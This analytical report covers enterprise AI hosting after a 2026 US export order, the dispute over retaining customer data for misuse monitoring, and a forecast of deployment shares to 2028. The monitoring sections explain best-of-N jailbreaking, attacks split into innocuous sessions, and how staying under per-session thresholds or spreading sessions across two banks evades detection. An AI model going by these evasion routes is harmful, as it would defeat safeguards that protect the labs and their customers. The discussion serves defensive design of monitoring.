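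The table shows what happened in June and what would probably happen under a broader order covering every closed American model. The June entries for the sovereign cloud and on-premises rows are hypothetical because Anthropic did not generally offer Fable 5 in either form.

| Arrangement | June 2026 | A broader order |
|---|---|---|
| Global service | Fable 5 stopped; older Claude models worked | Stops |
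| Region-pinned service | The same | Stops |
| Sovereign cloud | An existing copy could have kept running, with legal doubts | May run for a time, without new versions |
| Closed model on premises | The same as for a sovereign cloud | May run for a time, without new versions |
| Hosted open weights | Unaffected | Runs, unless the order also binds the host |
| Self-run open weights | Unaffected | Runs |

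A closed model on the customer's premises is safer from a sudden cut-off, but it is still subject to export law. Suppose a bank in Milan had received a copy of Fable 5 on 10 June. The order would not have erased it, but Anthropic would have needed a licence to send a repaired version, and perhaps also to send the key if the machine had to request one at each restart. The order also covered re-exports and transfers within a country, so the bank might have needed permission to copy the model to its Madrid branch or give it to an outside operator in Milan.

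It is unclear whether a letter addressed to Anthropic would have bound the bank directly. But the Commerce Department could have written to the bank as well, and a bank with American business would be unwise to ignore it. The licence also exposes the bank, because a lab that ships weights will probably insist on a right to suspend their use when the law requires it. The government's legal case might also be stronger here than it was in June, because shipping weights abroad looks much more like an ordinary export than answering requests over the internet does.

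A second closed supplier would have been enough to cover the June withdrawal, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available. But two American labs are not fully independent, because both operate under the US government. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Switching also takes preparation. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for every internal tool that called the models, including tools that adopt the newest version automatically, and to check whether their own validation rules allowed the replacement. A bank that starts this work after the cut-off may be without its agent for longer than the order lasts.

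### Open weights as insurance

*Sovereign by necessity?*, published by Woodward and Rogoyski in August 2026, is the fullest argument so far for treating open-weight models as protection against a cut-off. They start from the June order, which in their view showed that a government can withdraw a frontier model without notice and that customers usually have no remedy under their contracts. Most countries can't afford to train a rival model, and the cost keeps rising, but they can afford the machines to run models that others have trained. The paper estimates that enough machines for a country's government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

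The paper recommends that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different "producer" governments, and that they also hold an open-weight fallback locally and practise switching to it. It counts only the United States and China as producers, so taken literally, the advice is to pair an American supplier with a Chinese one, which many Western banks would refuse to do.

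The paper finds open weights "at once more capable and more politically exposed" than people assume. Kimi K3 made open weights a much stronger fallback, but if Washington had gone ahead with restrictions on Chinese models, it could have controlled both a customer's main model and its backup. A local copy of the weights reduces this risk.

A single bank would find it hard to justify the hardware needed to run one of the largest models. Suppose its agents attempt 1,000 tasks a day and an employee can do each failed task for $50. Suppose also that a closed model completes 85% of the tasks and an open one 65%, roughly the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Ergo on Amazon's own software tasks.

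| Choice | Extra tasks for staff per day | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, no backup, 19-day cut-off | 850 | About $810,000 |
| Closed model, open-weight backup, 19-day cut-off | 200 | $190,000, plus the cost of the backup |
| Open-weight model all year | 200 | $3.65 million |

The backup saves about $620,000 per cut-off. Renting enough chips for Kimi K3 would cost about $2.2 million a year, so the bank would need three or four cut-offs a year to justify renting them only as a backup. A smaller model, or an agreement with a European hosting company to run the bank's copy when needed, would be much cheaper. These estimates ignore price differences between the models, and they understate the harm if the bank can't find enough staff at short notice.

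Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the June withdrawal is a single case and may prove an aberration, but they argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. That seems right, but it supports having a backup more than it supports moving daily work to an open model. On the figures above, a bank with no backup would have to lose its closed model for about 86 days a year before it would do better using the open one every day.

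## The 2026 dispute over keeping customers' data for safety monitoring

The June export order kept customers from using Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, but Anthropic's own data retention rule kept some of them away for longer. All users had to accept that their prompts and the model's answers would be stored for 30 days, which many regulated organisations found hard to reconcile with their obligations. The resulting dispute is the clearest test so far of what happens when customers want confidentiality and a lab wants to monitor for misuse.

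### The 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applies to what the company calls Covered Models, which are substantially more capable than earlier models and would be more dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six in November: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list, so a bank with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement can still use it under that agreement.

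The rule applies wherever the model runs, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It changed nothing for customers without a ZDR agreement, because Anthropic already kept their data. Customers with one had to turn on retention for the new models, usually in a separate workspace. On Microsoft's cloud, they needed a separate subscription. When Amazon or Google runs the model, the retained data stays in that company's storage, not Anthropic's.

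Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that by default none of the company's staff can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty requires keeping it longer.

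Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version had an independent 1% chance, 300 versions would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect that the same person has already failed 200 times. Anthropic also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns, which attackers can split into tasks that look harmless, and thieves who use credentials stolen from an honest company.

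Even before this dispute, zero-retention services kept some data. OpenAI's version keeps prompts and answers out of its monitoring logs, but its machines may hold an encrypted working copy of a prompt for up to 24 hours to avoid processing it again. The results of background tasks stay on disk for about ten minutes. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because American law requires it to report them. These exceptions are much narrower than a 30-day record of everything a bank's agents read and wrote.

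### The reaction

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article gives no number. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, decided not to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Microsoft limited its own employees' use of the model, even though it sells Claude to its cloud customers.

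The same article quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. Anthropic added that it could lose business if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

OpenAI did not adopt a retention requirement. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, it promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) and previewed a new monitoring system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). It also criticised recent frontier models that came with a retention requirement, without naming Anthropic. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was about to soften its rule. On 1 September, 12 weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

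Anthropic seems to have come under pressure from its own customers to change course before OpenAI published its post. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that a group of banks had spent months working on the design with Anthropic, so the work must already have been under way. Anthropic clearly had competition in mind, and it may have affected the timing.

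### How OpenAI's system works

Suppose a bank uses PSP in its strictest form, which OpenAI calls ZDR with Private Safety Processing. When the bank's software sends a prompt and the model answers, OpenAI's ordinary safety checks examine that exchange in isolation. The prompt and answer then go into storage that the bank controls, and OpenAI keeps no copy after processing. An automated system later searches related exchanges in that storage for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get around a safeguard or an agent that continues after being told to stop.

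If the system finds a problem, the bank gets a full alert and OpenAI gets only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to restrict the account. OpenAI's staff can't open the exchanges, even flagged ones. The bank investigates with its own records and can share some of them with OpenAI, for instance to appeal a restriction.

In a second form, called Private Retention, the record stays encrypted on OpenAI's machines. When OpenAI announced it, the company promised that the customer would control the keys and that OpenAI's staff would have no copy. Customers have less choice about using it than the announcement suggested, because the current terms let OpenAI make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after written notice, and move them to Private Retention. In that case, OpenAI's staff may review the content only if the law requires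 it.

Another exception, Safety Retention, goes further. OpenAI can apply it to a customer, again after notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read whatever its classifiers flag. OpenAI can therefore impose something close to Anthropic's June rule, but on one customer at a time. The terms don't define severe risk, so a bank would need to ask OpenAI what would trigger the exception.

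### How Anthropic's system works

EFS starts instead with a retention rule and gives the customer control over the stored data, with much the same result. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes three options that a customer can turn on separately: its own storage, its own encryption keys and fully automated review.

With all three on, a bank's request still goes to Claude, but the record goes into the bank's own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under the bank's keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. Any flag goes directly to the bank, whose staff review it, so no one at Anthropic has to look at the content.

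Reports differ on how long the data will be stored. DeepLearning.AI's article says it will still be kept for 30 days, but in a new location, while The Stack reports that customers will store it under their own retention policies. A bank that could set the period to one day would defeat much of the purpose of storing data for detection. Anthropic seems more likely to set a minimum period, since it argues that detection needs data from a meaningful stretch of time.

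Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing and moving the data. This should be cheap, and the staff who review the flags will cost far more. A billion tokens of English text take up about four gigabytes, so a bank whose logs grew by that much every day would hold about 120 gigabytes at a time. At a typical price of two or three cents per gigabyte per month, storing that would cost about $3 a month, plus charges for reading and transferring it.

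The table compares the two systems with the arrangements they are meant to replace.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Strict zero retention | PSP with customer storage | EFS with all options on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the record | Anthropic, or the cloud company | No supplier | The customer | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; eligible customers can add their own | – | The customer | The customer |
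| What the software reads | 30 days of prompts and answers | One exchange at a time | Related exchanges over time | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the lab learns from a flag | The content, if a reviewer opens it | The type of activity | Category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer, if it has its own logs | The customer; OpenAI decides on restrictions | The customer |
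| Main exceptions | Anthropic can keep flagged content longer, for up to two years | Suspected child abuse images | The same images; OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a customer | Conditions for human access, not listed in the announcement |

The last entry for EFS is based on a remark by Scott DePasquale, who heads the bank group that helped with the design. Help Net Security quotes him saying that the banks had defined "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", which implies that a human may look under some conditions.

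### One stolen credential, four outcomes

Suppose a thief steals a bank software developer's credential and uses it to prepare a break-in at one of the bank's suppliers. The thief spreads the work over ten sessions with an AI model in a week. In one session the model explains how a login system works, in another it checks code for mistakes, and in a third it writes a script that contacts many servers at once. A developer might ordinarily ask for any of these. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports a similar example from OpenAI, in which each conversation looks like routine research until someone reads them together.

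A rough calculation shows how much it helps to combine clues across sessions. Suppose that one credential in 100,000 is stolen, and that each session contains a clue three times as common in attacks as in honest work. After one session, the chance that the credential is stolen is only about 1 in 33,000. After ten sessions, if the clues are independent, they multiply the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000, and the chance rises to 37%. Real clues overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still justify a phone call to the developer. Making the single-session filter more sensitive would not achieve this, because it would constantly flag honest developers.

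Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, its software compares the ten sessions and flags the credential. A reviewer at Anthropic reads the text, works out what the thief is planning, and can then block the credential and warn the bank. The reviewer also sees whatever else the sessions contained, which might include the bank's source code or customer details.

Under strict zero data retention (ZDR), the lab keeps no text from one session to the next, but it may still keep a count of high-risk requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests by risk, warns an organisation that repeatedly reaches a high level, and cuts off its access to the model if this continues, usually after seven days. A careful thief would stay below that level in every session. The bank's own logs could still reveal the attack, because a ZDR agreement limits only what the supplier keeps, but the bank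 would need its own software to search them.

With PSP, the ten sessions stay in the bank's storage and OpenAI's software links them. The bank's security team receives the alert, opens the sessions, asks the developer about them and cancels the credential. OpenAI receives a signal, such as "high-severity cyber activity", and can restrict access if the bank is slow to respond. It can't tell from that signal whether the developer was running an authorised security test, so it may also block legitimate work until the bank explains.

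With EFS, the process would be much the same up to the alert, and stolen credentials are one of the things it looks for. The bank's team would then take over. In its announcement, Anthropic does not explain whether it would step in if nobody at the bank responded over a weekend.

Both systems are weaker than full retention if the thief has credentials from two banks and uses each for five sessions. On the same assumptions, each bank's record contains five clues with a combined weight of 243, so the chance of theft appears to be only about 1 in 400. A lab that holds both records can compare them. If each bank holds its own, the lab needs a way to combine the evidence without combining the text, and neither announcement describes one. A dishonest employee is also a problem, especially one who helps run the storage or handles the alerts.

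### What the banks obtained

Large regulated buyers won custody of the stored record, and the design kept automated detection across sessions. The buyers had practical reasons to want custody. A bank that lets a new supplier store sensitive data has to notify its own customers, change contracts and audit the supplier. It avoids this by storing the data in a cloud account it already has. Rules may also restrict who can see confidential legal material or market-sensitive information, and the bank's own staff already have clearance to review it.

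These buyers had unusual bargaining power. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The testimonials it published are favourable, as one would expect. Wells Fargo's says, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." A small hospital can ask for the same terms, but the access request form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that applying does not guarantee access. The hospital would also need someone to read the alerts.

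Before EFS came out, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). EFS moved Anthropic most of the way to OpenAI's position. Gogia also pointed out that detecting behaviour over time requires retaining some information, and that zero retention shifts the work of investigation to the customer.

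Custody of the record also covers less than it may seem to, because the model still reads every prompt and the monitoring software has to decrypt the stored text to analyse it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. It adds that neither lab had published an independent audit or its exact criteria for misuse.

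Confidential computing could narrow that gap by letting a customer check which software is reading the record and block any other software. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, argues for it in a conference talk. But Tetali also lists unsolved problems in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a particular problem because misuse changes quickly. If a bank has to approve each new version of the detection software, it may still be running an outdated version when a new attack begins.

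The legal protection is uncertain too. During *The New York Times*' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, and OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it never had their data. The case is harder when a bank keeps the logs in its own account but a lab's software can open them. The CLOUD Act's reach depends on who controls the data, and a lawyer could argue that regular access amounts to control. The bank's keys help only if the lab can't use them for anything except monitoring.

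### The interim period

Both systems arrived gradually. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consulting firm Convective, dates the start of PSP's rollout to 22 September. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper that month, and its data terms now cite an appendix on Private Retention from that paper. By late November, those terms listed ZDR with PSP as available to customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

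Anthropic had hoped to make EFS broadly available in the autumn. It has opened a beta, but its help page still described a phased rollout after the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early December, neither system had much of a track record, and neither lab's announcement included figures for how many attacks its system catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and now 5.2 with zero data retention. The offer is temporary and covers a company's internal applications, although some products built on Claude can extend it to their business customers. Filters that check each request in real time still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse.

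Anthropic had argued that it could not properly detect some attacks without stored data, but it then agreed to let some customers use its strongest generally available models for at least three months while it stored none of their data. Restricting the offer to internal use excludes anonymous members of the public, but it would not stop a thief with a developer's credential. Anthropic may have judged that the risk from selected customers was small for a short time. It had also learned that many of them would not use the models otherwise, which would have left it without the revenue or the data.

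## A forecast to the end of 2028, with numbers

At the end of 2028, region-pinned services will probably do more than half of the agent work at banks and hospitals, and a little under half at EU public bodies. Open-weight models will probably do between an eighth and a quarter, depending on the group. Closed models on the customer's own premises will do a few percent. These figures are this report's judgement, because published forecasts measure other things. The steps below show each input, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it.

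### What the research firms predict

Most published forecasts come from Gartner, IDC and Forrester, which sell research to technology buyers and suppliers. These firms rarely explain their methods, and their forecasts mostly count organisations. IDC predicted in October 2025 that 60% of organisations with sovereignty requirements would move sensitive workloads to new cloud environments by 2028. According to IT Pro's *How geopatriation is reshaping global cloud strategies*, Gartner expects that by 2030, more than three-quarters of enterprises in Europe and the Middle East will have moved at least some of their virtual workloads to a local or regional provider. A bank that moved its payroll to a French host could count towards both figures even if all its agents used Claude in Frankfurt.

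Tiffany's *Private Cloud Adoption Predictions Driven by AI Workloads* gives a more relevant IDC forecast, that 40% of large enterprises will adopt private clouds for AI by 2028. Broadcom sponsored the post, yet its own survey found that 56% of large organisations already ran production AI in a private cloud or expected to. The two firms must be using different definitions, or IDC doubts that all those organisations will follow through.

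Spending forecasts are more precise but easy to misread. Gartner (2026) forecast in February that spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would reach $80 billion in 2026. China accounts for 59% of that, so most of the spending is in a market where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell. Gartner expects European spending to rise from $6.9 billion in 2025 to $12.6 billion in 2026 and $23.1 billion in 2027.

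Gartner adds that this spending will shift 20% of current workloads from global to local providers, and that 80% of the spending will come from new systems or old ones not yet moved to a cloud. An article on longform.social takes the 20% to mean that businesses will move a fifth of their existing workloads off the large clouds by 2029. But the two percentages add up to 100, so Gartner may only mean that a fifth of the sovereign *spending* comes from work that leaves a global provider. That would be a far smaller change, about $4.6 billion in Europe in 2027.

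Other forecasts are too vague to score. Gartner (2026) predicted in January that 35% of countries would be "locked into" region-specific AI platforms by 2027, up from 5%, and gave no method. The underlying report, *Gartner Predicts 2026* (Gupta, Ruud and colleagues, 2025), was finished by October 2025, so it doesn't reflect the events of 2026. IDC expects 75% of companies' AI workloads to run on "hybrid fit-for-purpose infrastructure" by 2028. Workloads are a better unit than countries, but almost any mixture of machines would fit that description.

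Few of the firms' forecasts can be checked, and the results are mixed. IDC once predicted that by 2026, 90% of companies' uses for large language models would be training small ones, which looks nothing like what companies do with them. Forrester's *Scoring Our 2025 Cloud Predictions* counts two of the firm's predictions as right, one as early and two as not fully borne out. The deadline for two more is this month. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* predicted that at least 15% of enterprises would shift towards AI on private clouds during the year, and Forrester (2025) predicted that no European enterprise would leave the large American clouds entirely.

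Forrester (2026) made what may be the most useful of these forecasts, though it contains no number. On 30 September, after the June withdrawal, Forrester predicted that Europe would "selectively reset, not sever" its main technology relationships and that new sovereignty rules would have limited effect in the near term. This fits the timetable of the proposed EU Act, which would hardly apply before mid-2028.

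*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues for a much larger change. It claims that open-weight models have already matched closed ones on most tasks, that inference is becoming almost free, and that a government that holds the weights can't lose them through a supplier's decision. The June withdrawal supports the argument about suppliers. The claim of parity, made in March, looks weaker after Amazon's December comparison, in which the best open-weight model completed about 20% of the longest tasks and the best closed model completed 73%.

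### Fitting a curve to the banks' move to the cloud

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. A logistic curve describes this pattern:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s is the share in year t, k is the speed, and t₀ is the year in which the share reaches one half. The equation is equivalent to ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − t₀), which is a straight line, so two observations are enough to fit it. Large euro-area banks put about 2% of their IT spending into the cloud in 2021 and, on the lower reading of the European Central Bank's figures, about 8% in 2025. The left-hand side therefore rose from −3.89 to −2.44, an increase of 1.45 in four years, so k is 0.36.

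| Observations used | k | Year the share reaches half | Share in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in 2021, 4% in 2023 | 0.36 | 2032 | 20% |
| 2% in 2021, 8% in 2025 | 0.36 | 2032 | 21% |
| 4% in 2021, 17% in 2025 | 0.40 | 2029 | 40% |
| 4% in 2023, 17% in 2025 | 0.80 | 2027 | 69% |

The projection for 2028 therefore ranges from 20% to 69%, depending on which official figures are used. The last row is the least reliable because it combines two series that may use different definitions. The assumption that everything eventually moves matters less over such a short period. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 60% reduces the second row from 21% to 19% and the third from 40% to 35%.

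Gartner's figures for European sovereign cloud are even less useful for estimating a ceiling. They grow by 83% in 2026 and 84% in 2027, and without a slowdown we can't tell where they would level off. They are also forecasts, so fitting a curve to them would only reproduce Gartner's assumptions.

The level of the cloud curve is little help in forecasting agents, since most of them already run on someone else's machines, but its speed is a useful guide to how fast cautious organisations change where they run things. A k of 0.36 to 0.40 multiplies the odds, s / (1 − s), by a little over two in two years. Nobody has published how much of a group's agent work self-run open weights do today. If the share were 5%, that speed would raise it to about 10% by the end of 2028, and a k of 0.80 would raise it to 21%.

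### Why agents may not follow the curve

Agents will probably spread faster than the cloud did, since banks have no decades-old agents to rewrite. Gibson (2026) reports a Forrester prediction in *In 2027, AI could account for 20% of all business tech spend*. That would put AI above the share that the cloud took some fifteen years to reach at large euro-area banks, within about five years of ChatGPT's release.

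Fast adoption tends to favour whatever is available at the time. A bank that deploys hundreds of agents in 2027 will mostly use the region-pinned services it can order that year. If a better on-premises product arrives in late 2028, it will have to displace agents the bank has already tested.

Faster progress in AI could also make using a weaker model a bigger disadvantage, even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind. Mozilla estimated that a lag of 4.4 months let the best closed models handle tasks 1.7 times as long as open-weight models could. Those figures imply that the length of task a model can handle doubles in just under six months. If it doubled every three months, the same lag would let closed models handle tasks 2.8 times as long.

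This matters because the forecast weights each task by the time a skilled person would need. Suppose a bank's agents do 1,000 one-hour tasks, 200 of them (20%) on open weights. A new closed model then lets the agents do 50 more tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. The bank still runs the same 200 tasks on open weights, but their share of the work falls to 200 hours in 1,800, or 11%.

Progress helps open-weight models too. Once a cheap model can sort insurance claims reliably, a better one adds little, and each year this becomes true of more routine work. Which effect is larger depends on how much long, difficult work banks give to agents. Supervised firms have been slow to give agents much freedom, so the forecast assumes that routine work will still make up a large part of the total in 2028.

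### The calculation for one bank

Take an imaginary bank that insists on keeping 15% of its agent work on its own premises. Closed models serve 40% of that, which is 6% of all the work, and leave 9% for open weights. Of the other 85%, the bank gives a tenth to open-weight models because they are cheaper, which adds 8.5%. Open weights then do 17.5% of the work in all. As a formula:

open-weight share = r(1 − c) + (1 − r)p

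where r is the share kept on premises, c is the closed models' part of that, and p is the open-weight part of everything else.

Around these values, raising p by one percentage point adds 0.85 points to the open-weight share, while raising r by one point adds 0.5. The effect of r is smaller because closed models take some of the work that stays on site, and a tenth of the on-site work would have gone to open weights anyway. So the open-weight share depends more on a bank's view of cheap models for ordinary work than on its rules for the most sensitive work.

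### Replacing the inputs with evidence

None of the main laws forces banks or hospitals to keep agent work on premises, so r depends on what they prefer and can manage. The calculation from Broadcom's survey put 6% to 17% of agent work in private clouds, with a middle estimate of about 12%. For EU banks, that estimate falls by about 2 points because some of those machines are in hosting companies' buildings, and rises by 2 because the banks are concerned about foreign suppliers. It rises by another 2 because of the June withdrawal, since a bank that installs a backup model will probably give it some routine work. It falls by 1 because the labs' new monitoring systems let banks keep custody of their own records, which gives them less reason to leave. The result is 13%.

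The forecast for US banks is 11% because the worry about foreign law doesn't apply to them, though the largest already have private clouds. For hospitals it is 6%, since few can staff an AI cluster and the suppliers of their records systems will choose where many of the agents run. For EU public bodies it is 15%, mainly because they include defence ministries and other users of isolated networks.

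Recent surveys might suggest much higher figures. Technical Review Middle East's *On-premises AI infrastructure surges amid sovereignty concerns* reports that 55% of enterprises choose on-premises AI infrastructure, according to research by Omdia and Schneider Electric. This figure again counts organisations, and Schneider sells power and cooling equipment for data centres. Respondents may also overrate their control. In IBM's *The Digital Sovereignty Index* (2026), 82% were confident that they could prove sovereign control, but only 26% could meet the strongest standard of proof.

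The forecast sets c at 30% for banks and hospitals, instead of the imaginary bank's 40%. A customer can run Google's Flash models or a model from Mistral or Cohere on site, but not the newest Claude or GPT. For public bodies, c is 25%, because a buyer that wants independence from suppliers gains less from a licensed model.

The best starting point for p is Menlo Ventures' estimate that open-weight models did 11% of American companies' language-model work in late 2025, wherever the models ran. The figure was 19% a year earlier. If it kept falling at the same logistic rate, it would be about 2% in 2028. If open-weight models instead gained share as fast as the cloud did at euro-area banks (k = 0.36), it would reach 27%. The forecast for US banks is 17%. This is above 11% because of newer open-weight models, including an American one from Amazon, but no higher because open-weight models are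 weak on long tasks.

The last inputs divide the closed-model work that remains in clouds by provider. Three American providers held 70% of Europe's cloud infrastructure market in 2025 and European providers held 15%, according to Broadcom. Buyers seem to know that this is hard to change. *Is full digital sovereignty achievable?* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 59% of businesses think full sovereignty is unrealistic, and *Dependencies that once delivered efficiency must now be treated as potential business* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that analysts doubt European organisations could feasibly divest from foreign technology.

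Cost also holds back sovereign clouds. IDC's *The high cost of sovereignty in the age of AI* (2026) says that they often cost more than ordinary regions, and that running parallel systems could triple integration costs. An agent that reads files in a sovereign cloud and reports to a head office elsewhere needs extra software to stop data leaking across the border. The labs' surcharge for a fixed location is only about 10%, so a bank satisfied with a region-pinned service avoids much of this expense and work.

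Public bodies have stronger reasons to pay. French law already requires protected clouds for some state data, and other governments may act before the EU does. The International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's software with the open-source suite OpenDesk after American sanctions cut off some of its officials. This case involved office software rather than AI, but few private companies have experienced a cut-off so directly.

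| Input | US banks | EU banks | Hospitals | EU public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work kept on the customer's premises (r) | 11% | 13% | 6% | 15% |
| Closed models' part of that (c) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Hosted open weights' part of all other work (p) | 10% | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Remaining work: sovereign cloud | 1% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Remaining work: global service | 30% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
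| Remaining work: region-pinned service | 69% | 80% | 75% | 64% |

For EU banks, the 13% kept on premises consists of 3.9% on closed models and 9.1% on open ones. Hosted open-weight models make up 12% of the remaining 87%, or 10.4% of the total. The other 76.6% runs on closed models in clouds, with 61.2% on region-pinned services, 7.7% in sovereign clouds and 7.7% on global services.

### The forecast

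The table gives the central estimate for each share of agent work on 31 December 2028, with an 80% range in brackets. If the ranges are well judged, about four in five should contain the true value. "Hospitals" means American and European hospitals. No group includes China, where the mix must be very different.

| Arrangement | US banks | EU banks | Hospitals | EU public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
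| Global service | 24% (10–42) | 8% (3–20) | 17% (6–35) | 4% (1–12) |
| Region-pinned service | 55% (35–72) | 61% (40–76) | 65% (45–80) | 45% (25–62) |
| Sovereign cloud | 1% (0–3) | 8% (2–18) | 4% (1–10) | 21% (9–38) |
| Closed model on premises | 3% (1–9) | 4% (1–10) | 2% (0–6) | 4% (1–10) |
| Hosted open weights | 9% (3–20) | 10% (4–22) | 8% (3–18) | 15% (6–29) |
| Self-run open weights | 8% (3–18) | 9% (3–20) | 4% (1–11) | 11% (4–23) |

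The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows today's shares. The shares also move together. If self-run open weights reach 20% at EU banks, hosted open weights will probably be above 10% too, because both would benefit from better models.

The forecast counts Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud as a sovereign cloud, despite its American owner. Counting it as a region-pinned service instead would move about 3 points from the sovereign cloud row to the region-pinned row for EU banks, and about 6 for public bodies.

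The hospital column is the least certain because it rests on an older survey about predictive models and on the expectation that Epic and similar suppliers will keep using large clouds. If a big records supplier switched its agents to an open-weight model to save money, the hospital figures could change within a year without any hospital making a decision.

Checking the forecast will require better data than anyone publishes now. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed British firms every two years since 2022, so they should run another survey in late 2028. If they asked where each agent's inference runs and how many hours of work the agent replaces, the answers would be a good test of the EU bank column, although Britain is outside the EU. If large banks ran more than a fifth of that work on open weights in their own buildings, that would be strong evidence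 against the forecast.

### Five events that would change it

The next table lists publicly observable events, with a deadline for each, the chance that it happens by then, and its effect on the EU bank column. The chances and effects are judgements too. An event late in 2027 could still affect where agents run by the end of 2028, since the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude.

| Event | Deadline | Chance | Change for EU banks, in percentage points |
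|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic sells a current model that ordinary companies can run on their own premises | 30 September 2027 | 25% | Closed on premises +6; region-pinned −4; self-run open −2 |
| The EU adopts the Cloud and AI Development Act with binding requirements for banks | 31 December 2027 | 10% | Sovereign cloud +4; hosted open +2; region-pinned −6 |
| The EU's Court of Justice strikes down the EU-US Data Privacy Framework | 31 December 2027 | 15% | Sovereign cloud +3; region-pinned +1; global −4 |
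| An open-weight model reaches 80% of the best closed model's score on tasks that take a person more than a day | 31 December 2027 | 25% | Hosted open +6; self-run open +4; region-pinned −10 |
| A US order makes a lab withdraw a released model from European customers for at least a week | 31 March 2028 | 20% | Hosted open +3; self-run open +3; region-pinned −6 |

Progress by open-weight models on long tasks has the largest effect because it would remove the main reason to pay for a closed model. The best open-weight model on Amazon's longest tasks, Ergo, currently scores 28% of what Claude Fable 5.2 does. The effect would be about as large at US banks and smaller at hospitals, which depend more on their suppliers' choices.

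A second withdrawal would have more effect than the first, which customers could still treat as an accident. The change is still a modest six points, because many banks would respond only by improving their backup. An order covering every closed American model would have a much larger effect, especially if it lasted for months.

For public bodies, when the EU Act is adopted matters more than how it treats banks. If Parliament and the Council have not adopted it by the end of 2027, the sovereign cloud share for public bodies should fall by about 4 points and the region-pinned share should rise by the same amount. Some ministries would move early, but others would wait for the final criteria before paying for a migration.

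The central estimates already allow for the chance of each event, so they should also be revised if an event hasn't happened by its deadline. The breakthrough on long tasks has a 25% chance and would add 10 points to the open-weight share at EU banks. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the estimate for that share should fall by about 3 points, from 19% to 16%, because the original estimate is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

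## What labs can still see and stop in each arrangement

If the forecast is right, by the end of 2028 the labs will no longer be able to see some of the agent work at regulated organisations. At EU banks, about a fifth of the work would run on open-weight models and another eighth on closed models in sovereign clouds or on the banks' own premises. But the work that stays on region-pinned services matters more for oversight, because what the lab can see there depends on the retention terms in each contract.

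### Seeing and stopping

A lab that runs its own model can stop harm from misuse or misbehaviour by blocking a single request, suspending an account, or repairing or withdrawing the model. It can see harm by looking for patterns across many requests, investigating incidents afterwards, and learning how people generally use the model. A lab can keep much of its power to stop harm even after losing most of its ability to see it.

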